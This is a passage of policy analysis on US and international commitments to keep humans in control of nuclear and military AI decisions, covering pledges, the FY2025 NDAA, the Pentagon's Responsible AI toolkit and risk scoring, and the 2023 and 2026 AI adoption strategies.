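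The bill took its definition of an autonomous weapon from Directive 3000.09, which covers systems that select and attack targets. Warning software that only reports an attack would not meet that definition. The bill mentions informing a decision only in its opening findings, where the senators quoted the Nuclear Posture Review and the February declaration. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Guerra, 2024) therefore overstates the ban when it describes the bill as requiring human oversight of everything that informs a launch.

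The bill never became law, and ETO AGORA lists it as defunct.

### A promise that China could share

In May 2024, State Department official Paul Dean told reporters that in a case of nuclear use the "decision would only be made by a human being", and said the United States would welcome similar statements from China and Russia, according to Fox News. His statement was narrower than the written American policy, which also covers informing the decision. A narrower promise is easier for another government to match, but it would commit that government to less.

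China made such a promise six months later, when President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in November 2024 and agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The NSCAI commissioners, who had doubted in 2021 that Beijing would ever make such a commitment, would have counted this as progress. But the statement does not cover sensors, warning software or advice to leaders, the areas where AI is most likely to enter nuclear command.

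The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* called the statement encouraging but pointed out that it did not define how the commitment should work in practice. The paper proposed that, at a minimum, leaders should know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to question its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. In the earlier false-alarm illustration, the President would have known that the 97 percent figure came from software but would hardly have had time to question it.

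Other nuclear powers have since made their own statements, which are not equivalent. Russia told the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference that human involvement and judgment play a "decisive role" in its nuclear forces. It has also opposed including the term "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because the term has no clear legal definition. India promised in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would stay under human control, and Pakistan has urged all nuclear powers to endorse the principle.

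### The framework that became a rule and then lapsed

In October 2024, the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 and an accompanying framework for managing the risks of AI. The framework barred national security agencies from using AI to remove a human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing the President's nuclear decisions. For a time, this gave American officials a firmer commitment than a pledge.

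This explicitly mentioned AI, which the 2022 pledge in the Nuclear Posture Review had not. It also barred agencies from certain actions, whereas the review had only described what the United States would do. It did not specify which actions were "critical".

President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 "rescinds and replaces" the Biden memorandum, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), which says the older memorandum burdened AI adoption. The framework took its authority from the Biden memorandum, so it has almost certainly lapsed too. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, criticizes the change mainly as a threat to civil liberties safeguards.

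The Trump administration kept the pledge but changed its wording. A month before signing the new memorandum, it told the treaty conference in its report that a human would stay in the loop "in all cases" when officials inform or carry out a presidential decision to start or end nuclear use. The 2022 version had promised this for "all actions critical to" informing and executing those decisions. Without that phrase, nobody can avoid the promise by arguing that an action is not critical. But the new wording could also mean that one person somewhere in the process is enough, whereas the old wording called for a person at every critical action. The administration may only have wanted to shorten the sentence.

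### What Congress has put into law

Congress's defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*) makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It lists three things AI could compromise: the functioning of weapons, the checking of messages from commanders, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions.

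The second item helps with a case that the 2022 pledge left unclear, in which software alone decides whether a launch order is genuine. An error by the software could block a real order or pass a false one. Under Section 1638, an official would have a good argument that such software compromises a safeguard, although the law does not require a person to check the order.

The third item applies only after the President has decided, and the "positive human action" could be an officer turning a key. The officer need not know whether the decision rests on good information. The law does not require a human to take part in informing the President, and in a separate passage Congress wrote that AI could strengthen the security of early warning networks. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, describes it as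 allowing AI in early warning while leaving the final authorization to humans.

Section 1638 is a statement of policy. It does not cut off funding, assign an office to check compliance or set a penalty, so an official who ignored it would face few direct consequences. But because it is law, a new President cannot rescind it, so it should last longer than a memorandum.

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a stronger limit in its draft for fiscal year 2027. The Arms Control Association reported that the draft would prohibit AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more freedom on military AI in general. On October 22, 2026, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense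 Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to include limits in the final act.

If the Senate's wording passes, it will be the strongest US rule so far on who decides whether to use nuclear weapons, but it will not cover the software used to inform the President about what is happening.

### The Trump–Xi talks of November 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control".

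Bessent's version is much broader than the Biden–Xi statement, because it would cover a frigate's interceptors as well as a nuclear launch. It is also weaker in one respect, because "involved" could describe an officer who watches a system work, while "control" at least suggests that the officer can change what it does. Without an agreed text, neither government can cite specific wording that the other has violated.

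### Whether anyone can check a pledge

No rival can confirm that a nuclear power is keeping such a promise. Satellites can photograph missile silos and inspectors can count warheads, but a warning center looks the same from outside whether or not its software requires an officer's approval. Governments are unlikely to show rivals the code, since anyone who understood it could look for ways to fool it. Even if they did, engineers could change it after the inspectors left.

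Even full access would not be enough to verify compliance, because a log can show that an officer approved every alert but not whether the officer thought about any of them. The United States might also find it hard to check its own compliance with the 2022 pledge, because the public text does not list the actions that count as "critical".

The promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons is easier to believe, because few leaders have reason to break it. The main exception is a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack, the fear behind Russia's "dead hand". The temptation to cheat is greater with warning and analysis, where commanders have good military reasons to want more automation, as General Cotton's testimony showed. The broader promise, which also covers warning and analysis, therefore needs more checking, and Biden and Xi left that part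 out.

One argument for the pledge is that it can work without inspectors because it changes what a government's own officials do. An official writing the requirements for a new warning system can cite the pledge to insist on a human approval step. Once engineers have built that step and crews have trained on it, removing it takes time and money. Kahn expected repeated commitments to have a similar effect between countries by gradually establishing what responsible behavior looks like.

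Some evidence from the United States supports this. The Biden administration turned the pledge into a rule for agencies, Cotton repeated it as a condition on his plans for AI, and the senators who wrote the 2023 bill quoted it as a reason for a ban. These examples show that the wording spread, but not that any official has rejected or redesigned a system because of it. The public record on nuclear purchases is too limited to tell whether any has.

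Guerra argued that an American law on human oversight would itself build confidence with China, and that Congress could pass one without waiting for talks that Beijing had tied to concessions on Taiwan. China could read the law and know that a President could not quietly drop the rule. The October 2024 framework offered no such assurance and lasted less than 20 months. The law would not let China inspect American computers, but a ban on spending would give Congress and its auditors, who can see classified programs, something definite to check.

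Talks could add to this without exposing any code. Governments could tell each other how a warning reaches their leaders, which steps require a person to act, and what that person can see besides the computer's conclusion. Depp suggested the regular meetings of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as the best place to start. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that an official nuclear risk dialogue among the same five governments did not cover AI. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice.

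## The 2022 Responsible AI plan and the 2023 adoption strategy: risk handled by continuous deployment

In June 2022, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks signed the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a plan for turning principles and pledges into work for the engineers, testers and buyers of weapons and software. In November 2023, the Defense Department published a separate strategy for spreading AI through the forces. It relied mostly on continuous deployment to find and correct faults. This method suits much software, but not a system whose first serious error could start a war.

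### Turning five principles into 64 tasks

*A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, gives one reason the department needed such a plan: the five principles had developed the department's thinking but were "not sufficient" to guide everyone who develops, buys and uses AI. One of the plan's foundational tasks was to standardize the department's language and definitions.

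The plan had 64 tasks, covering governance, the trust of the troops who operate AI, the life of a product from design to use, and the requirements a system must meet. Teams across the military services and other offices own the tasks, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which took over JAIC's work, coordinates them, according to its *Responsible AI Toolkit*.

The work on trust is directly relevant to automation bias. The department wanted operators to have "justified confidence", meaning that they should rely on a system where it has been shown to work and doubt it elsewhere. A missile-warning crew has no real attacks to learn from, so it cannot build that confidence in a month the way operators of a supply program can.

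Requirements matter because officials write them before anyone designs or tests a system. If officials required a ship's defenses to hold fire when a single drone strays over a boundary, the contractor would have to design for that case and show in tests that the defenses hold fire. If the requirement covered only speed and accuracy against incoming missiles, nobody would have a contractual reason to consider the stray drone.

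### Questions about stopping a system

CDAO released its Responsible AI toolkit on November 14, 2023, twelve days after the adoption strategy. The toolkit consists mainly of questions for project teams to answer at each stage, from the first idea to retirement, with a list of more than 70 software tools that could help. CDAO called it the "cornerstone" of the 2022 plan and a "minimum viable product", a first version to improve through use.

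The toolkit is voluntary and has no "legal or policy authority" of its own. CDAO marked some questions as gates that a team should settle before moving on, but each project can adapt them. Weapons programs have a stronger reason to use the toolkit, because Directive 3000.09 requires them to show plans for following the five principles and the 2022 plan, and CDAO suggested the toolkit as a way to do so.

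CDAO addresses shutdown at several stages. For the assessment stage, its *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* asks whether there is a process for "system rollback and/or stoppage". For systems already in use, CDAO told teams to set up procedures for disengaging, deactivating or rolling back any that show unintended behavior. Rolling back means returning to an earlier version of the software, an option that the "governable" principle does not mention. This option is useful because a captain who cannot safely switch off a ship's defenses might still be able to run an earlier version.

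Like the directive's rules on deactivation, these questions establish that a procedure exists but not that the system will comply.

CDAO's main technical method for meeting the "governable" principle is competence estimation, in which software estimates how reliable its output is in a particular case. One way to do this is to detect inputs unlike anything in the training data. A program trained on pictures of ships in clear weather might flag a ship in fog for a person to decide. CDAO acknowledged that this addresses only part of the principle's requirement to "detect and avoid unintended consequences". Competence estimation would not have prevented the battle in the strait, because the frigate's system could have identified every approaching object correctly and with justified confidence.

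The toolkit comes closer to addressing escalation in its questions about risk. CDAO told teams to consider indirect effects and "possible emergent behaviors", and to ask whether they had considered "impacts to other nations, allies, and partners" and whether any treaties needed review. A thoughtful team could use the question about other nations to study how China might interpret a new patrol drone, but because the question doesn't mention rivals or crises, a team could also answer it with a paragraph on sharing data with Britain.

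CDAO also asked whether the devices in a swarm had been tested together. Such testing is a practical way to keep part of the 2018 promise to consider "emergent effects", though it covers only devices on the same side.

Under another provision, teams should have a plan for updating their assessments when the "geopolitical context has changed", which would certainly include a crisis over a strait. But a risk assessment takes days or weeks, so the team would have to write the crisis version in advance.

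### How the toolkit scores an unlikely catastrophe

The toolkit's method for scoring risks is in CDAO's *Defense AI Guide on Risk*. Assessors rate how bad each possible event would be, from minor to extreme, and how probable it is, from very unlikely to very likely. A table converts the two ratings into a number. The assessors then choose safeguards, score the event again, and add up the scores in six categories. The political category includes international relations, so assessors could enter the risk of an unwanted war there.

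In the guide's worked example, the score for an extreme risk falls from 12 to 4 when safeguards change its probability from "likely" to "very unlikely". The guide defines "very unlikely" as anything from roughly 0 to 20 percent.

That range is far too wide for a catastrophe. A system with a 15 percent chance of setting off a war would get the same score, 4, as one with a one-in-a-million chance. If a war would kill 100,000 people, the expected number of deaths is 15,000 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Since the scores add up, five trivial risks with a score of 1 each would outweigh the risk of war.

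The guide's sample rule for accepting a system is a partial safeguard. It requires every risk to score below 6, each category to total less than 30, and no risk of harm to people or the environment. A system that risked causing a war would fail the last condition, but every weapon would fail it too, so a weapons program would need a different rule. CDAO left the choice of thresholds to the decision maker, and wrote that the guide's questions were meant to prompt thought, not to decide whether a system goes ahead.

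The guide is better than most at recognizing that systems affect one another. If one AI system depends on another, assessors multiply the second system's risk score by the strength of the dependency and add the result to the first system's score. For example, a score of 7 with a 30 percent dependency adds 2.1. But CDAO defined a dependency as one system needing another to do its job, and the Southern frigate only reacted to the Northern drones without needing them. Although the guide acknowledges that a system and its surroundings can influence each other, its formula covers only dependencies between AI systems.

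A team could fix most of this without new research by adding a separate category for events that must never happen and requiring an estimate more precise than "0 to 20 percent" for each.

### A strategy for decision advantage

The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) replaced both the 2018 AI strategy and a 2020 data strategy. Its goal is "decision advantage", which Hicks described in her foreword as equipping people "to make better decisions faster". The department listed five outcomes that make up this advantage:

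- awareness and understanding of the battlefield
- plans and forces that adapt to circumstances
- "fast, precise, and resilient kill chains", a kill chain being the steps from finding a target to striking it
- supplies that keep flowing under attack
- efficient business operations

Two of these outcomes have opposite effects in a crisis. A commander who understands the battlefield better is less likely to mistake a stray drone for an attack, and CSIS similarly suggested that AI could calm a crisis. But a faster kill chain leaves less time to discover a mistake. The department did not discuss how to balance the two.

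Much of the strategy concerns routine matters such as data quality, cloud computing and hiring. Nextgov's *DOD's AI adoption efforts are starting to pay off, Pentagon official says* (2024) reports that Michael Horowitz, by then head of a Pentagon office for force development and emerging capabilities, described early uses of the new tools as still mostly mundane. Hicks wrote that the department had learned "crucial lessons" about the technology's limitations, and her foreword gave data quality and network infrastructure as examples of remaining work.

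### How continuous deployment is supposed to reduce risk

The Department of Defense expected wider use of AI to create technical vulnerabilities. It wrote that it would manage these risks "not by flawless forecasting, but by continuous deployment powered by campaigns of learning". Behind this sentence is a method called agile development, which commercial software companies have used for decades:

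1. Developers build the simplest version that people can use.
2. Troops or office staff try it in their real work.
3. Users, subject experts and testers report what went wrong.
4. Developers release a better version within "hours or days".
5. The cycle repeats, and tools that succeed in rigorous tests spread through the forces.

The department gave the example of someone who asks for an advanced model to support decisions. That person could get a simple dashboard first, find out what it cannot answer, and then ask for something better, so that both sides learn before anyone spends much money.

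In context, "these risks" refers to technical vulnerabilities, and the method suits them. An enemy who finds a vulnerability in a network will use it, so a department that takes days to release a fix is safer than one that takes months. But the department applied the same reasoning more widely on its risk management page, where it wrote that each release cycle "will incrementally reduce risk".

The sentence compares continuous deployment with flawless forecasting, which nobody can do. Engineers who cannot predict every fault can still limit the damage a fault does. Directive 3000.09 takes this approach by confining an autonomous weapon to the time and area its commander intended. An imperfect forecast is also enough to identify the few uses in which a mistake would be disastrous, so that experiments can avoid them.

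### Where learning by deployment breaks down

Developers can learn from deployment only if errors happen often enough, somebody notices them, and the department can repair the harm.

| Use of AI | How often errors appear | Who would notice | Whether anyone can repair the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which helicopter parts will wear out | Every week | Mechanics | Yes, by inspecting the part again |
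| Summarizing reports for a headquarters | Every day | Only a reader who checks the original | Usually, if someone catches it in time |
| Identifying targets | During combat | Often only investigators, afterward | No |
| Warning of a nuclear attack | In a handful of crises over decades | Possibly nobody before a launch | No |

A hypothetical example shows how much the first condition matters. If a maintenance program makes 1,000 forecasts a week and gets 5 percent wrong, mechanics will see about 50 errors in the first week, and developers can start looking for a pattern the next week.

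Suppose a warning system has a flaw that would produce a false report of an attack in 5 percent of serious crises. After 20 crises, which might take half a century, there is a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) that the flaw has never caused a false report. The department would then have a dangerous system with a spotless record. In the other 64 percent of cases it would have found the flaw, but only through a false alarm during a crisis.

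The report summaries fail the second condition. An officer who accepts a fluent but wrong summary won't report the error, so the developers hear that users are satisfied. The department expected rapid feedback to help its offices "more consistently meet user demands". That is a fair measure for a business tool, but in a commander's decision aid it could reward unwarranted confidence, since officers under pressure may prefer a confident answer to one with caveats.

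Frequent updates also affect the other side. Officers who have watched a rival's ships for years learn how close they can fly a drone before the radar locks on. If the rival changes its software overnight, that knowledge may no longer be correct. The update might make a ship safer by its engineers' own tests and still make an encounter more dangerous, because one side no longer knows how the other will react.

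The department could reply that deployment is only one way to run a "campaign of learning", and the strategy does call for continuous experiments and exercises with other countries. War games and simulations let people make fatal mistakes without killing anyone, and RAND recommended them for studying how new systems might escalate a conflict. They address part of the problem well, because a simulated crisis can reveal that a crew accepts false warnings too readily. But neither exercises nor simulations can include the rival's real software.

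Continuous deployment is therefore the right method for the helicopter program but reckless for attack warning. One more sentence limiting the method to uses where errors are frequent, visible and repairable would have made the strategy much safer. The department promised "risk-adjusted" governance, which leaves room for such a limit, but it did not say which uses need stricter treatment.

### The page on risk management

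The strategy has a page titled "Risk Management". Most of it concerns risks to the strategy itself, meaning things that could prevent the department from adopting AI quickly and well. The department discussed:

- planning budgets for technology that develops unpredictably
- coordinating decentralized offices whose work depends on one another
- theft and exploitation of American technology
- threats to privacy and civil liberties
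- unintended bias that spreads through poor data

The strategy's text does not contain the words "nuclear" or "escalation". It also does not contain "accident" or "miscalculation", both of which the department used in some form in its 2018 summary. "Unintended" appears twice, each time before "bias", and "stability" appears once, in reference to software. The clearest reference to physical danger is in an appendix on data, where one question for data managers is whether flawed assumptions could lead to "potentially fatal outcomes".

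The same page says that the department expected rivals to adopt the same technologies. As in 2018, the department treated this as a reason for speed, and it concluded that it had to develop AI quickly while guarding its lead and keeping to American laws and values. It did not consider what might happen when two militaries that had both moved quickly met each other.

The page addresses loss of control only in the last word of its closing commitment to AI that is "responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable, and governable". Readers have to know the governable principle already to see that it includes the ability to switch a system off.

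GAO had criticized the 2018 strategy for listing risks without a way to reduce them. The 2023 strategy does offer a general way to reduce risk, but its list leaves out the risks for which that method is least suitable.

### Which document should carry the risk

These omissions have a reasonable defense. An adoption strategy is a management plan, and this one had no authority over nuclear policy. The Nuclear Posture Review already promised a human in the loop, and Directive 3000.09 already governed autonomous weapons. Repeating a rule in several places also creates slightly different versions of it, which can cause trouble, as the nuclear pledges show.

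Horowitz presented the department's policies as parts of a whole. In January 2024 he called the Political Declaration "a really clear demonstration of a throughline in our commitment to responsible behavior", according to Breaking Defense. The 315th Airlift Wing, an Air Force Reserve unit, reported on its news page that around the same time he cited recent strategy updates meant to align AI adoption with wider defense strategy. On this view, the adoption strategy should be judged alongside the other policies, because officials are supposed to follow them all.

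Testing guidance is also consistent with this defense. The Department of Defense's *TE of AIES Guidebook* (2025), on testing AI-enabled systems, lists emergent behavior and "calibrated trust" among the areas where testing will be critical. Calibrated trust means trusting a system as much as is warranted, so the guidebook addresses automation bias, which the adoption strategy never mentions.

The objection is that people who build systems read the adoption strategy first. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* cites the 2023 adoption strategy, that strategy's 2026 successor and the National Defense Strategy as its authorities. In the 2023 strategy, the Defense Department gave its military services and other offices 60 days to name a team responsible for carrying it out, and promised performance measures linked to the strategy's goals. A program manager choosing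 between a measured goal and an unmeasured caution in another document will usually pursue the goal.

Cross-references would answer much of this objection, but the adoption strategy has few relevant ones. It refers readers to the 2022 Responsible AI plan but does not mention Directive 3000.09, which the 2018 summary cited, or the Nuclear Posture Review.

An engineer who retrains an autonomous weapon's targeting software and releases the new version overnight is doing what the adoption strategy encourages. If the change is substantial, however, the directive requires a new senior review. The strategy does not refer to the directive, so a team that read only the strategy would not learn of this rule, although CDAO quoted it in its toolkit.

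This defense also holds only if some other document covers each danger, which is doubtful for software that advises commanders. The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, and the nuclear pledge covers only actions critical to a President's nuclear decisions. A program that warns an admiral that a neighboring country is preparing to attack may fall outside both. It does fall within the adoption strategy, whose purpose is to spread tools that help leaders decide faster. The department's AI principles also apply to such a program, but they no longer contain the word "escalatory".

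So the defense succeeds for nuclear launch and mostly succeeds for autonomous weapons, where a single cross-reference would have been enough. It fails for decision aids because, if the adoption strategy does not warn that a faster assessment can start a war, the people who build the software may not get that warning from any other document on the list.

### Generative AI arrives

The text of the 2023 strategy does not mention generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or computer code. On June 27, 2023, the department cleared the strategy for publication, seven months after the release of ChatGPT and four months before releasing the strategy to the public.

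A separate toolkit followed in December 2024. It keeps the structure of the 2023 toolkit and adds 33 software tools and a guide to help people decide whether generative AI suits their task. The guide is a sensible step because it lets them conclude that it does not. Radha Plumb, then head of CDAO, said that accelerating the use of AI "requires that our leaders and warfighters trust AI-enabled tools", according to the Department of Defense. In that remark, she gave more weight to the danger that people will trust the tools too little than to the danger that they will trust them too much.

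### January 2026: "speed wins"

Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a new AI strategy on January 9, 2026. It was one of three coordinated memoranda that he promoted in a speech three days later, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

The strategy is six pages long and far more direct than its predecessors. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". Neither the 2018 summary nor the 2023 strategy contains such an explicit ranking.

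Hegseth did not define "alignment". In AI research, the word means that a system behaves as its developers or operators intend. Imperfect alignment in this sense is the second meaning of losing control, and if Hegseth meant this, he was accepting some risk of it in order to move faster. But he may have meant only agreement among offices, in which case he was telling officials not to wait until everyone had signed off. Elsewhere in the memorandum, he used "aligned" and "aligns" once each, both times for policies that agree with one another. The technical meaning is more natural in a sentence about the risks of military AI, but the memorandum does not make clear which he meant.

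In the technical sense, the claim is too general to be right. Moving slowly probably is the greater risk for software that drafts travel orders, but for software that recommends a response to a missile warning, a few months' delay does little harm compared with a serious error. One of Hegseth's seven lead projects automates office work, while another, Agent Network, would use AI agents for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The memorandum ranks the two risks the same way for all seven. In 2019, the Defense Innovation Board had instead recommended more caution when technology was less mature and the possible damage greater.

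| Subject | 2023 strategy | 2026 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | New versions within hours or days | The latest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release |
| Testing | Testers take part in the feedback cycle | Testing is one of the areas in which officials must remove "blockers" |
| Responsible AI | Design and use that follow the five principles | Models without "ideological 'tuning'" or company limits on lawful military use |
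| Measures of success | Performance measures to be agreed later | Speed of deployment, length of operating cycles, use and effect on missions |
| Nuclear weapons and escalation | No mention | No mention in the public text |

The 2026 strategy keeps the older idea of learning through use. Hegseth wanted "continuous field experimentation", with feedback "within days not years" and updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". He also wanted CDAO to set criteria for robust experiments. But testers were among the people who found the errors in the 2023 cycle, and their position is less secure under the 2026 strategy.

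Hegseth ordered officials to "eliminate blockers to" a list of activities that includes "test and evaluation and certification". The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he saw testing requirements among the obstacles. Read literally, the order would instead remove whatever hinders testers, which could make systems safer. In his speech he said that barriers in these areas "are now treated as operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

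A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, but the Department of War did not specify in the memorandum whether the board may waive the directive's weapons reviews, which have their own waiver procedure under the deputy secretary.

The 30-day target makes it harder to learn from deployment, because experience with one model is only partial evidence about the next, which may have different faults. If a headquarters changes models every few months, its staff may never use one long enough to see its rarer errors. There is still a good argument for replacing models quickly, since newer ones often make fewer mistakes and an old one may have known weaknesses. Slowing the schedule only for the few systems that could contribute to a war would preserve most of the benefit of quick replacement.

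Hegseth applied the same priorities to funding, writing that future decisions would depend mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for their missions. He listed no measure of errors, near misses or false alarms. A team that found a dangerous flaw and withdrew its system for six months would therefore score worse than a team that had not looked for flaws.

The memorandum's section on "Responsible AI" is subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" and does not mention the five principles. It requires contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use", which rules out safeguards like those Anthropic refused to give up, and it directs CDAO to align all existing AI guidance with the new strategy. The principles remain in place so far, and CDAO offers its toolkit under the department's new name. However, "Responsible AI" now has two official meanings, and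 only the older one includes the ability to switch a system off.

Another of the seven projects, GenAI.mil, would give three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models "at all classification levels". Those staff presumably include intelligence analysts, but the memorandum contains no disclosure rule like the one General Shanahan wanted for assessments that feed into nuclear options.

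The word "nuclear" does not appear in the public text, and Hegseth used "escalate" only to mean referring a dispute to a more senior official. He touched on the subject in one line about Project Grant, which would change deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The memorandum does not explain this further. Deterrence through changing pressure could give leaders more choices than a fixed threat, but it also gives a rival more signals to misread. A classified annex describes other special initiatives and may deal with these risks.

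Hegseth also told the department to approach "risk tradeoffs" as "if we were at war". That approach makes sense in wartime, because soldiers die while a useful system waits for approval. But the worst outcome of a peacetime crisis is war, and a system worth its risks in wartime may cause that outcome.

Annett and Giordano responded to the new strategy within two weeks in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026). They argued that AI on the department's networks helps determine which data count as valuable and which options a commander sees. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), they called for doctrine that establishes who has authority when AI shapes a decision, keeps commanders accountable, and addresses "escalation dynamics". Doctrine is a promising place for such rules because officers train on it, while few will read a strategy for buying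 software.
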